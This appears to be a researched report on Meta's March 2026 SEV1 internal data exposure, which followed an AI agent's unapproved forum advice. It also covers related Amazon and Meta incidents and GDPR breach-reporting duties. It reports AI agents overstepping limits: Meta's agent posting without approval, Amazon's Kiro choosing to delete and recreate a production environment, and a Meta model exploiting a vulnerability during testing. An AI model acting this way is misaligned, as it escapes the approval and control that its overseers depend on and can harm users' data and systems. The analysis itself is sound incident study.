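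There is little evidence on how often software developers check AI advice. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study records whether people relied on an answer, but few measure whether they tried to verify it, and field studies of workplace tools are rare. The closest evidence for coding work is the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which most testers approved a dangerous command. However, the experiment measured refusals, and some testers who approved the command may have read it first. It also involved a prompt during a coding session rather than a forum answer that someone had decided to follow.

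### When a check is worth the time

Checking everything an agent produces would remove much of the reason for using one. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers, not figures from Meta, to show when a check is worthwhile.

Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's answers are wrong, that checking an answer takes 15 minutes (0.25 hours), and that a check catches 80 percent of errors. Checking would then catch an error in 16 of every 1,000 answers (0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016). It would save time overall if an uncaught error loses more than 0.25 / 0.016, or about 15.6, staff-hours on average.

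The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Average loss above which a check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 staff-hours |
| The check takes 5 minutes | 5.2 staff-hours |
| The check catches 31 percent of errors, the rate Beck and colleagues found for errors of definition | 40.3 staff-hours |
| The person checking bears only a tenth of the loss | 156 staff-hours |

The last row shows why a sensible employee may check too rarely. Suppose an error takes 100 staff-hours to find, repair and investigate, spread over several people. A 15-minute check then saves the company 1.6 hours on average. If the engineer who followed the advice personally loses only 10 of those 100 hours, the same check saves that engineer just under 10 minutes on average. The engineer therefore has no selfish reason to check, although checking would benefit the company. If the loss falls on users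 whose data other people can open, it may not appear in anyone's working hours.

Experience can also mislead people into skipping checks. Most wrong answers cause little trouble, because a command fails and the engineer tries something else. Suppose 99 in 100 errors waste one hour each and the last wastes 2,000. The average loss is about 21 hours per error, so checking saves time overall under the original assumptions. But only one answer in 5,000 leads to the 2,000-hour error. An engineer who follows ten answers every working day would go about two years, on average, before meeting one, and would meanwhile see many skipped checks do no harm.

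The 15 minutes are better spent checking advice where an error would do serious harm. Advice that changes who can open data nearly always needs a check, unlike advice on how to format a report, which hardly needs one. But someone who does not realize that a change affects access will wrongly assume that it hardly needs a check.

Experiments partly support the idea that people check more when they have something to lose. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the advice less and answered more accurately, but the payment only partly restored their caution. Beck and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect from a small bonus (£0.75)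 that went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. They suggest that the task may have been too hard for extra motivation to help.

People reject fewer answers when rejecting them creates extra work. When Beck and colleagues required participants to correct each figure they rejected, participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. An employee who rejects an agent's answer likewise has to find another one.

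### Which checks would have prevented the incident

Clayton told The Verge that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". Clayton is probably right about the cause, since the advice would have stayed on the forum if the engineer had not acted on it. But according to Engadget's account of the incident report, other unspecified issues also contributed to the breach, so fixing one of those might have prevented it too. The engineer had also posted the question because they did not know the answer, so it is strange to expect them to have "known better".

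The asker's easiest check would have been to ask the requesting engineer whether they had read or tested the answer, which would have revealed that nobody had reviewed it. The asker could also have consulted the team that ran the affected system or looked for the advice in the system's documentation. Asking the agent to explain its answer would have been less useful. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones because they make checking easier.

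A trial run could also have caught the error, but only if the asker had compared who could open the data before and after the change, on a test copy with the same permissions as the real system. Confirming that the original problem was gone would not have been enough. No source reports whether such a test copy existed.

Each of these steps depends on somebody suspecting a problem, and the asker apparently did not. Other checks do not need suspicion because the system runs them on every relevant change. It can block a change to access rights until the owner of the data approves it, stop a change that would unexpectedly enlarge the group with access, or apply a change to a small part of the data first and reverse it automatically if a test fails. A careful engineer can imitate some of this by asking for a second opinion, but cannot make every colleague do the same. The public accounts do not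 list which checks of this kind Meta had in March or establish whether any of them failed.

The legal cases that Blanchard and colleagues cite place responsibility on both individuals and organizations. Courts have penalized lawyers for filing AI-invented citations without the verification their profession requires. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. These cases differ from that of an employee following advice from an employer's own tool, but in both, responsibility depended on more than whether someone could have checked the information.

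An automatic check also corrects the imbalance in the worked example. The company pays to build and run the check and bears most of the loss when an error gets through, so unlike a single engineer, it has a reason to pay for one.

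## How the change exposed data, and what SEV1 means

The asker's change let Meta employees open company and user data they were not authorized to see. No source describes the change itself, but one ordinary edit can have that effect because of how large companies control access to data.

### How one edit can open data to thousands of people

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines who can open which data. When an employee requests a file or a database table, the software identifies the employee, looks up the rule for that data, and allows or refuses the request. In a large company the rules usually name groups, such as a team or a department, because thousands of individual permissions would be too hard to keep up to date. An employee can open whatever their groups can open, so a small edit to a group can affect many people.

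Suppose 40 people belong to a group that can read 300 tables. A program in another department needs to read one of those tables, so an engineer adds the whole department of 5,000 people to the group. The program now works, but the edit created 1.5 million new permissions (5,000 × 300) when the program needed only one, for one account to read one table.

An engineer can also loosen the access rules on the data itself, copy the data to a place with looser rules, or connect it to an internal tool that many people use. Even a change unrelated to permissions can expose data. For example, it might disable the service that checks permissions in a system that lets every request through when that service is down. Any of these would fit the public accounts of the March incident.

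The software normally checks whether the engineer may make such a change, but not whether everyone who gains access should have it. This is how employees "without authorization" could open data at Meta that company policy did not entitle them to see. They did not have to break into anything, and some may never have noticed that they had more access than before.

Least privilege reduces the damage from such mistakes. If each of the 300 tables had its own group, the same careless edit would have opened only one table. A company can also prevent most engineers from changing permissions. But someone has to be able to change them, and if that was part of the asker's job, least privilege would not have stopped them.

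Tarek Nseir, who co-founded a company that consults on business uses of AI, told Down that nobody would give a junior intern "access to all of your critical severity one HR data". This is sensible advice about what an agent should be able to read, but it does not fit the reported events well. No source reports that the agent could open the exposed data, and its part in the incident was only to post an answer. The permissions of the asker, who made the change, and of the engineers who gained access through it mattered most.

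Large companies also build their systems to spread changes quickly. Ben Maurer was the technical lead of the team responsible for the performance and reliability of the user-facing products at Facebook, now Meta. In *Fail at Scale* (2015), he explained that new settings could quickly reach the whole network, so a bad one could cause failures everywhere just as quickly. To reduce this risk, Facebook automatically checked settings for simple errors, tried new ones on a few servers first, and kept old versions so engineers could go back to them.

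The trial on a few servers checked for crashes and other obvious problems. A change that makes data too widely accessible does not cause a crash, so such a trial would probably miss it unless it also compared who could read the data before and after the change.

Maurer also found that incidents were much rarer at weekends, although just as many people were using the site. In one six-month period, only two weeks passed without an incident: Christmas week and the week when employees wrote peer reviews. He concluded that the systems mostly recovered from machine failures by themselves, and that changes made by people caused much of the trouble. The March incident also resulted from an engineer's change, a long-standing problem at the company, although this time the advice unusually came from an AI agent.

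### How much data, and how many people

The Information reported that employees without authorization could access "sensitive company and user data". Engadget narrows the group to "some engineers", and Privacy Guides says the data was about employees and users. ComplexDiscovery says the data also included proprietary code and business strategies, but neither the opening of The Information's story nor The Verge's report mentions them.

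Reports describe the amount of exposed data only with adjectives. Down wrote of a "large amount", ITPro of "huge amounts", and TechCrunch of "massive" amounts. All three were following The Information, so the stronger words are not evidence of a larger exposure. The Decoder and Engadget write that "systems" became accessible, which suggests more than a single file or table, but neither names a system.

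At most, Meta's entire workforce of roughly 80,000 people could have looked at the data. This figure follows from Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, which reported in April that a planned 10 percent cut meant about 8,000 people. If only some engineers gained access, the number who could have looked was well below that.

The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to the better-supported accounts. That limited the chance of someone finding the data by accident, but it did less to prevent deliberate copying, since a program can copy a large table in minutes. To copy the data deliberately, an engineer would first have had to notice the new access, and no source reports that anyone did.

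### The additional issues

The wrong advice was not the whole cause. The Information's article mentioned further issues, and other outlets passed this on in different words:

| Outlet | Who identified the issues | What they affected |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Meta's internal report | They "led to the breach" |
| OnMSFT | Meta's internal review | They contributed to the breach |
| Privacy Guides | "The employee", speaking to The Information | They contributed to its severity |
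| Tech Jacks Solutions' *Meta AI Agent Acts Without Authorization, Triggers Sev 1 Data Exposure* | Not stated | They contributed to its scope |

Engadget's and OnMSFT's accounts are compatible, since an internal review would normally produce a report. Privacy Guides is harder to follow because its article has mentioned two employees by that point, and no other outlet reports that either spoke to the press. Engadget's attribution is more likely to be right because The Information had seen the incident report.

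The outlets also differ on whether the issues helped cause the breach or only made it more severe. In the first case, the asker's change might have been harmless without the issues. In the second, it would still have exposed some data, but perhaps less of it or to fewer people.

The example of the 300 tables shows the problem with naming a single cause. The engineer's edit opened all 300 only because someone had earlier put them under one group. If either person had acted differently, most of the exposure would not have happened. Meta's additional issues may have been earlier decisions like this grouping, or something else, such as a missing alarm or a faulty permission check. Engadget described a "domino effect" and The Decoder a "chain reaction", which also suggests several steps between the change and the exposure.

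The headlines that blame the agent therefore leave out part of the cause. So does the Meta spokesperson's statement that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. Both accounts end with the asker's change and do not explain why Meta's systems turned one engineer's mistake into an incident of the second-highest severity.

### What a SEV1 rating means

SEV is short for "severity". Many companies use the term, including Meta and the trading company Robinhood, according to Taro, a career site for software engineers. At Meta, it can also mean the formal report that an employee files about a problem.

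Meta's severity scale runs from 0 to 5, with 0 the most severe, according to *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) in Business Insider. SEV1 is therefore the second-highest level, and the accounts of the March incident all describe it that way. The numbering is easy to get wrong. Business Insider corrected its first version, and Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data* calls SEV 2 the second-highest level.

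Meta has not published the criteria for each level, which limits what outsiders can learn from the rating. The rating is good evidence that people inside Meta considered the incident serious, because they had four lower levels to choose from. It is not evidence that anyone opened the data or that a user was harmed, since a company can sensibly give a high rating to an incident that could have done great damage before it knows whether it did.

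Meta told The Guardian that the alert showed how seriously it takes data protection. The high rating could come from a cautious company or a very dangerous exposure, and without the rating criteria, nobody outside Meta can tell which explanation is better.

### How Meta reviews an incident

Maurer described a review method called DERP, for detection, escalation, remediation and prevention. Reviewers asked how the company had noticed the problem, whether the right people had got involved quickly, what they had done to fix it, and what would stop it from happening again or reduce its effects. They also asked which of these steps software could take over. The purpose of the review was to learn from the incident without assigning blame, and Maurer wrote that nobody had lost their job because an incident they caused came under review.

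He was writing about site reliability, not data exposures, and did not mention severity levels. Meta engineers later gave a similar description on the website of the engineering conference @Scale (2023). Monitoring systems constantly check the health of Meta's infrastructure and notify a person when they detect a problem. The engineers wrote that without monitoring, responders "would be flying blind". Once notified, responders bring together experts from different parts of the company to find the root cause and limit the effects.

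Meta was still holding reviews of some kind in 2026. After another exposure in June, employees asked who could attend a meeting about what had gone wrong, and a senior executive said that Meta would share the findings. No public source confirms that Meta still uses the four headings or the rule against blame, but the headings are still useful for sorting what is known about March.

Almost nothing has been reported about prevention. Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* reports that Meta emphasized the need for further measures, but it cites the outlet Trending Topics, which cites The Information. None of Meta's statements to The Verge, The Guardian or Axios mentions that need.

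| Heading | What is public about March | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Nothing | Whether an alarm or a person found the exposure, and how long after the change |
| Escalation | Meta rated the incident SEV1 | Who responded, how quickly, and when Meta set the rating |
| Remediation | Meta resolved the issue (The Verge) | Whether engineers reversed the change or did something else, and how Meta checked who had opened the data |
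| Prevention | Meta said more measures were needed (Techzine, third-hand) | What the measures were, and whether they concerned the agent, the asker's permissions or the additional issues |

It is hard to judge whether two hours was fast or slow without knowing when and how Meta detected the exposure. An alarm may have gone off within a minute, with engineers spending the rest of the time on a difficult repair. Or nobody may have noticed for most of the two hours, and then someone reversed the change in minutes. Meta would need better ways to undo changes in the first case and better monitoring in the second.

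An exposure is also harder to fix than the outages Maurer had in mind. Engineers can bring a site back by reversing the bad setting that took it down, but reversing a change that exposed data only stops new access, and anyone who copied the data still has it. Meta would have had to search its access records to find out whether anyone had copied the data, and those records may not cover every system.

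### The June exposure of employee-tracking data

Three months later, Meta had another large internal data exposure, which no source attributes to an agent's advice. It involved the Model Capability Initiative, a program Meta launched in April 2026 to record keystrokes, mouse movements and screen content on its US employees' work computers. Meta wanted to use the recordings to train AI to operate a computer the way a person does.

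WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported that on Monday 22 June, a Meta engineer issued a security notice saying that anyone inside the company could open data from its employee-tracking program. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that the notice referred to employee data across 45,000 tables in Hive, software for storing and searching very large data sets. The tables included private conversations, performance data and the full text of prompts. One employee said the data also included personal tax and medical records (Quartz, 2026). Meta rated the incident SEV 2 and paused the program.

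The best evidence on the cause comes from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who wrote on the day of the notice that the program's implementation had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. He had told employees in April that the project had completed that review, according to Platformer, and he had promised that the data would be "tightly controlled", according to Landymore's *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*. Meta had therefore decided in advance how to protect the data, but the program it built did not follow that decision. In May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition that warned of breaches and unauthorized disclosure.

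In both cases, employees could open sensitive data because of an internal fault, not an outside attack. Meta reported no sign of improper access either time, and it has not published how many people opened the data. The March exposure began with a change and ended within about two hours. Nobody has reported how long the June data was open, but it was at most about two months, since the program began in April. The June exposure was discovered because an employee reported it, which suggests that Meta's automatic monitoring either missed it or did not lead anyone to act.

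Meta's ratings of the two incidents do not simply follow how many people could see the data or for how long. The June data was open to the entire company, or about 72,000 people if the May layoffs removed 8,000 from a workforce of 80,000. The March data was open to some engineers for two hours, yet Meta rated that incident as more severe. One possible reason is that the March exposure included user data, while the June reports mainly describe data about employees. Meta may also have weighed the sensitivity of the data or the urgency of the repair.

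An approval step for agents would have held back the March post but would not have protected the 45,000 tables. An automatic check that regularly compared who could open sensitive data with who was supposed to have access could have caught both exposures, if it covered the systems involved and ran often enough to detect a problem within two hours.

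## What Meta said in public and what it left out

Meta has published no account of the March incident and has only made short comments to reporters, mostly in the days after The Information's article appeared. Most of these comments are probably true, but several are narrower than they first appear.

### "No user data was mishandled"

A Meta spokesperson gave this sentence to The Information for the first report. Tracy Clayton repeated it to The Verge, and ITPro reported that Meta also gave it to The Guardian. Its meaning depends on the word "mishandled", which Meta did not define.

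When Meta said that no data was mishandled, it may have meant that nobody misused the data, for example by copying it for a private purpose, or that nobody opened it without authorization. In a broader sense, a company mishandles data whenever it lets the wrong people open it. Meta's statement would be false in that sense, because Meta confirmed that this happened, so it presumably meant one of the narrower senses. The Decoder replaced "mishandled" with "misused", which makes the claim clearer than the spokesperson did.

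To support either narrower claim, Meta would need records of who opened the data during the exposure. To rule out misuse, it would also need to know what those people did with the data, which is harder because photographing a screen leaves no record in the system.

The sentence also covers only user data, although The Information reported that the exposure included sensitive company data. Meta may have focused on user data because the public cared about it most, but the sentence would be true even if an engineer had read confidential business plans during the two hours.

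### "No evidence" of access

Meta told Axios it had no evidence that any employee accessed the data. This is more useful than the statement about mishandling, because opening a file is a specific event that a system can record.

The separate claim that there was no evidence anyone took advantage of the access probably came from the unnamed source that Engadget cites, although The Decoder credits it to Meta's spokesperson and Privacy Guides writes only "reportedly". If so, Meta is on record about access, but the assurance about misuse is anonymous. If an engineer had opened a table out of curiosity and closed it again, that would contradict what Meta told Axios, but perhaps not what the source said.

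The strength of Meta's "no evidence" statement depends on how well the company searched. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 50 percent chance that someone opened the data. If Meta's records would reveal 90 percent of such cases and a full search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 percent (0.05 / 0.55). If the records would reveal only 20 percent of cases, it falls only to about 44 percent (0.40 / 0.90). If nobody has searched, it is still 50 percent. Meta could truthfully say "no evidence" in all three situations, and it has not described its search.

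Even if nobody opened the data, Meta may not have protected it well. Engadget suggested the harmless outcome may have been "dumb luck".

Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that Meta also said the data did not leak outside the company and the issue was contained. This is a stronger claim than "no evidence", and Meta would need records of downloads and outgoing transfers to support it. But Knowles does not quote the statement or name a spokesperson. She also says an engineer asked the agent for help directly and does not mention the forum, so her article is weak evidence of Meta's exact words.

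Meta chose its words more carefully in June, after the exposure of its employee-tracking data. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed by Meta employees" and was pausing the program while it investigated. The statement made clear that the finding was provisional, but it also left a gap, because "improperly" doesn't rule out employees having opened the data without realizing that they shouldn't have been able to.

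Meta gave more detail about the June incident. According to Outlook Business, Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel confirmed that the company discovered the problem on 18 June and that its first patch failed to secure the data. No Meta executive has publicly said when the company discovered the March problem or how it fixed it.

One employee wrote in June that there was no sign of "malicious access", but called it "super frustrating" that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised". The same complaint applies to the March exposure, because people whose data Meta promised to restrict have reason to object even if nobody looked at it.

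### What the agent did

Clayton told The Verge that the agent worked "within a secure development environment" and "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". By this account, the agent did not make the change that exposed the data. No source contradicts this, and a log of the agent's tool calls would confirm it.

If the agent had changed the access rules itself, Meta would have had to explain why a program could give more employees access to sensitive data with no person involved.

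But posting to a forum is also an action, and Meta confirmed to Axios that the agent did so without approval. In the statement to The Verge, Clayton called this "providing a response to a question", which leaves out that the response was public and that the engineer had not approved it. Someone who read only that sentence would probably imagine a chatbot answering its user.

The "secure development environment" may have existed without preventing the exposure. Such an environment normally limits which systems a program can reach, so it could have kept the agent away from the exposed data. But the agent's advice left the environment through the forum and reached an employee who may have had permissions the agent lacked. The incident revealed some of what the environment allowed, but Meta has not described the rest.

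### Whether a person could have given the same advice

Meta told The Verge and The Guardian that a human could have given the same bad advice. This is true of any single answer. The Verge replied that a human might have done more testing and "made a more complete judgment call" before sharing the information.

To settle the matter, Meta would have to compare how often agents and employees give wrong answers and how much damage those answers do. It has published no such comparison. It would also have to count how many answers each group gives, because agents that make fewer mistakes per answer can still make more mistakes in total. For example, employees who answer 100 questions and get 2 percent wrong post two wrong answers, while agents that answer 1,000 and get 1 percent wrong post ten.

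Meta's internal figures on software changes show the same difference between a rate and a total. According to TechSpot's summary of the Reuters investigation, changes to the code for Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220 percent in a year, while major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent. Incidents per code change therefore fell by more than half (1.4 / 3.2 = 0.44), which favors Meta. But Meta shipped only 36 percent more new or upgraded features to users, so incidents per feature stayed about the same (1.4 / 1.36 = 1.03).

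These figures are about code, not forum advice, and the counts may cover different parts of the company. They still suggest that Meta could be right about individual mistakes and yet have a growing problem, because its staff had to handle 40 percent more major incidents.

### Blaming the engineer

Clayton also said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". To show that the engineer was at fault, Meta would need to establish that a suitable check existed, that its rules or ordinary good practice called for it, and that the engineer skipped it. Meta has not said any of this publicly.

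There is a good case for Meta's position. An engineer who changes a system is normally responsible for the change, wherever the idea came from. If employees could excuse a mistake by saying an AI had recommended it, they would have less reason to check its advice. The answer carried a disclaimer, and the agent could not force anyone to follow it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and no source has reported that anyone misused the data. On this view, an employee made an ordinary engineering mistake after getting bad advice from a new kind of tool.

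Clayton's argument applies equally to other causes. The incident would also not have happened in this way if the agent had waited for approval, or if Meta had not given it permission to post. The additional issues in the incident report may have been just as necessary. Clayton named only the cause that involved an individual employee's judgment, although Meta controlled the agent's permissions and the access rules. Futurism's *Panic Stations* interpreted the statement as shifting the blame to human error. Blaming one engineer would also conflict with Meta's older practice of reviewing incidents without assigning blame, if the company still follows it.

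In The Guardian, Tarek Nseir compared the agent to a junior intern but directed his criticism at the company. If an intern with access to critical HR data did damage, most people would ask who had granted the access. The comparison fits the forum post best, because a manager who let a new intern answer technical questions for the team would probably want to read the answers before they were posted.

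Meta also told The Guardian that the alert showed how seriously it takes data protection. The alert shows that Meta treated the exposure as serious once someone had noticed it, but not how well Meta protected the data beforehand. A record of when the change took effect, when someone noticed it and when access ended would be much better evidence of that.

### Amazon's similar defense

A few weeks before the Meta incident, Amazon also blamed human error for a failure that involved an AI agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

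On 20 February, Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue. Meta later made a similar argument, that a person could have given the same advice.

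The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use).

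Amazon's explanation is partly convincing, because overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever has them. But an incident can involve both user error and AI error. According to the newspaper, a person gave an agent too much freedom and the agent then chose a destructive step, so either better permissions or a better choice by the agent could have prevented the outage. Kiro made the damaging change itself, so it was more directly involved in its incident than Meta's agent was in March. Meta therefore had better grounds than Amazon for saying that its agent had not directly caused the damage.

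Amazon's denial about a second outage shows how a narrow statement can mislead. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. Amazon had denied only that the event affected AWS, but a reader could easily have concluded that there had been no second event.

A different Amazon incident is much closer to Meta's, because in both cases a person acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. On 11 March, in the same week as the Meta exposure, Amazon published a second correction, this time about outages on its retail website. It acknowledged that one of the outages involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

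Amazon still maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the engineer's mistake. But unlike Meta, it explained where the wrong advice came from and admitted that its own systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also said it had fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

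Internal documents cast some doubt on Amazon's public account. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the Financial Times saw documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI was later deleted, before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to play down AI's role. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, was skeptical of the two rebuttals and wrote that Amazon's communications had shifted from "informing" to "coping".

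### What Meta has not published

Meta's incident report probably contains many of the missing facts. Some could be sensitive, since a detailed description of the access rules might help an attacker. Disclosing others, such as how long the search for improper access lasted or how many employees could open the data, would carry little risk.

| What Meta has not published | What it would help to settle |
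|---|---|
| The agent's name, model, permissions and approval settings | Why it could post without approval, and what the "secure development environment" restricted |
| The request to the agent, its answer, the disclaimer and the asker's reply | Whether the agent exceeded a clear request, and what warning the asker had |
| The change the asker made and the checks Meta required for it | Whether the engineer skipped a check or had none to use |
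| The additional issues | How much of the cause lay in Meta's own systems |
| The kinds and amount of data, and the number of users it concerned | How serious the exposure was |
| The number of employees who could open the data, and how Meta searched for access | How much "no evidence" is worth |
| The times of the change, the discovery and the repair | Whether the alert reflects good monitoring |
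| The repair and any new rules for agents | Whether the same thing could happen again |

As of early December 2026, there is no known public account of how Meta fixed the causes of the incident or whether it changed its rules for internal agents. Meta may have done both without announcing it, since a company has good reasons to tighten permissions after a SEV1 and does not have to disclose it.

Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI, were joining Meta's superintelligence lab with members of their team. Virtue AI made tools that test AI systems for weaknesses and restrict what they do while running. The internal memo about the hires referred to "increasingly capable agents" and to products for billions of people. Nothing public connects the hires to the March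 incident, and the hires do not show what an agent inside Meta may now do without approval.

In August, a Meta spokesperson said the company was investigating a different incident and would "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). During a security test, one of Meta's models had exploited a vulnerability after the testing company, Irregular, accidentally gave it internet access. The retrospective does not appear to have come out yet. In an October report on its own models' unintended actions, Anthropic named the model behind a false police tip, gave the date and explained what the model had been doing. Meta could publish the same kind of detail about the March incident.

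## Whether an exposure inside the company had to be reported

Meta may have had to report the March exposure to a regulator. Under European law, that depends mainly on whose data was exposed and how much risk that created for them, and Meta has disclosed neither. The American reporting rules examined below mostly cover other kinds of events.

### How European law defines a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. Under Article 4(12), a personal data breach is a "breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of such information, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. A breach can occur without the data leaving the company. European regulators' guidelines also count "incidents from internal processing that breach security principles", a passage that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024)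 emphasized in a decision against Meta. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) lightly update that guidance.

Article 33 places two duties on the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. It must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The European Data Protection Board says a company that knows little by then should send an initial notification and add to it later (EDPB, 2025). The controller must also keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

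For Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, the controller is an Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland. The American parent company is a processor, meaning it handles the data on the subsidiary's behalf. A report about those users' data would therefore go to the Irish regulator.

### The 2024 password decision

The Irish regulator's decision concerned user data that only Meta's own staff could open. In January 2019, a Meta security engineer found users' passwords in readable plaintext in internal logs, a small set on 7 January and a much larger one on 31 January. Meta's policy was to store only scrambled versions. Code changes to Facebook Lite, a version of the app for older phones and slow networks, had caused both incidents. The app's servers had logged the passwords before they reached the software Meta used to remove sensitive data from logs. Together, the incidents affected tens of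 millions of EU users.

Meta then searched its other systems and found readable passwords in about 109 data tables. Any employee with a legitimate business reason could open 57 of them. About 3,850 employees had run searches that returned user data of some kind from the tables. Meta's investigators reviewed roughly 118,000 of these searches by hand and found no evidence that anyone had abused the passwords. They had access records for 96.4 percent of the data sources, so the review was incomplete.

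Meta told the regulator about the matter on 21 March, seven weeks after the second discovery and a day after learning that the journalist Brian Krebs was about to publish the story. In its email, Meta said it did not consider the matter a reportable breach.

The regulator disagreed and fined Meta €91 million in September 2024. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* divides the total as follows:

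| GDPR article | What Meta failed to do | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 33(1) | Report the second incident within 72 hours | €8 million |
| 33(5) | Document either incident | €8 million |
| 5(1)(f) and 32(1) | Protect the passwords with appropriate security measures | €75 million |

More than four-fifths of the fine was for poor security, not for failing to report or document the incidents.

### Whether data must be opened for a breach to occur

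Meta argued that there had been no breach, because being able to open data is not the same as opening it. It also argued that "disclosure" requires someone to communicate the data and someone else to receive it knowingly. The Data Protection Commission rejected both arguments. It interpreted "access to" data as including the opportunity to obtain it, so the passwords stopped being confidential once unauthorized employees could open them. Those employees had signed confidentiality agreements, but Meta had not authorized any of them to see readable passwords.

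Meta has a point about the wording, because the definition requires a breach of security that leads to disclosure or access, and the regulator treated the availability of the passwords as both the breach and its result. But under Meta's interpretation, a company with poor access records might rarely have to report anything, because it could not tell whether anyone had opened the data. The regulator's interpretation avoids this problem. It also does not require companies to report every trivial mistake, because the exception for breaches unlikely to pose a risk still applies.

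In *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of “Personal Data Breach”*, the law firm Matheson describes the regulator's approach as broad and advises businesses to examine internal security incidents in detail and document every breach.

Meta is challenging the decision in court. The Irish Times (2025) reported in January 2025 that the Irish High Court had allowed the company to seek judicial review, and that Meta had begun a separate appeal. Meta claims, among other things, that the regulator misinterpreted the definition of a breach. No ruling appears to be public. If Meta wins on that point, an exposure in which nobody opened the data might not count as a breach.

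### Applying the test to the March exposure

Under the Irish regulator's interpretation, the March exposure was very probably a personal data breach if the user data that The Information mentioned included data about people in the EU. The data did not need to include names. In the password case, the regulator treated passwords as personal data even when they were stored without a name or user ID, because Meta could trace them to their users.

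No source identifies the countries of the users whose data was exposed in March. A large set of records would probably include Europeans, since Facebook already had 286 million daily users in Europe in 2019, but a small set might not. The GDPR also protects employees, so the exposed company data could matter too if it included information about staff in Europe.

The 72 hours start when the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly before then. If the American parent discovers the breach, it must tell the Irish subsidiary without undue delay, and the subsidiary normally counts as aware once it has been told. Nobody has reported whether or when the subsidiary was told. If it knew on the day of the exposure, which was between 9 and 15 March, any required report would have been due between 12 and 18 March, no later than about the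 day The Information published its story.

Whether Meta had to report also depends on the risk. The guidelines list seven criteria for assessing it, and most of the facts needed to apply them are missing:

| Criterion | What is known about March | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of breach | Unauthorized employees could open data for almost two hours | Whether anyone did |
| Nature, sensitivity and volume of the data | It included "sensitive" company and user data | What it contained and how much there was |
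| Ease of identifying people | Nothing | Whether the data included names, account numbers or similar details |
| Severity of the consequences | Meta said no user data was mishandled | What an employee could have done with the data |
| Characteristics of the people affected | Nothing | Whether they included children or other vulnerable people |
| Characteristics of the company | Meta holds data on a very large number of people | Whether the exposed system held data on many of them |
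| Number of people affected | Nothing | The number of users, and how many were in the EU |

The two password incidents suggest that the duty to report an internal exposure depends on how large it is and how quickly the company can rule out abuse. The regulator accepted that it may have been reasonable not to report the first, because it involved a small set of passwords and Meta had satisfied itself within three days that nobody had abused them. The second was much larger, and Meta could not have ruled out abuse within 72 hours because its review took weeks.

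Meta had also argued that its employees were unlikely to abuse the data because it vets them, trains them and binds them by contract. The regulator accepted that trusted recipients can make a breach less serious, but not that this removed the risk when so many passwords were involved and Meta had not yet checked who had searched the tables.

The March exposure was less dangerous in that it lasted almost two hours, while the passwords had been open for about two months. Meta's access records for the passwords went back to 2014, but in March its investigators had only a short period to check and could plausibly have finished within 72 hours. If the exposure involved ordinary account details of a few users, and complete records showed that nobody had opened them, Meta would have had a good case for not reporting it.

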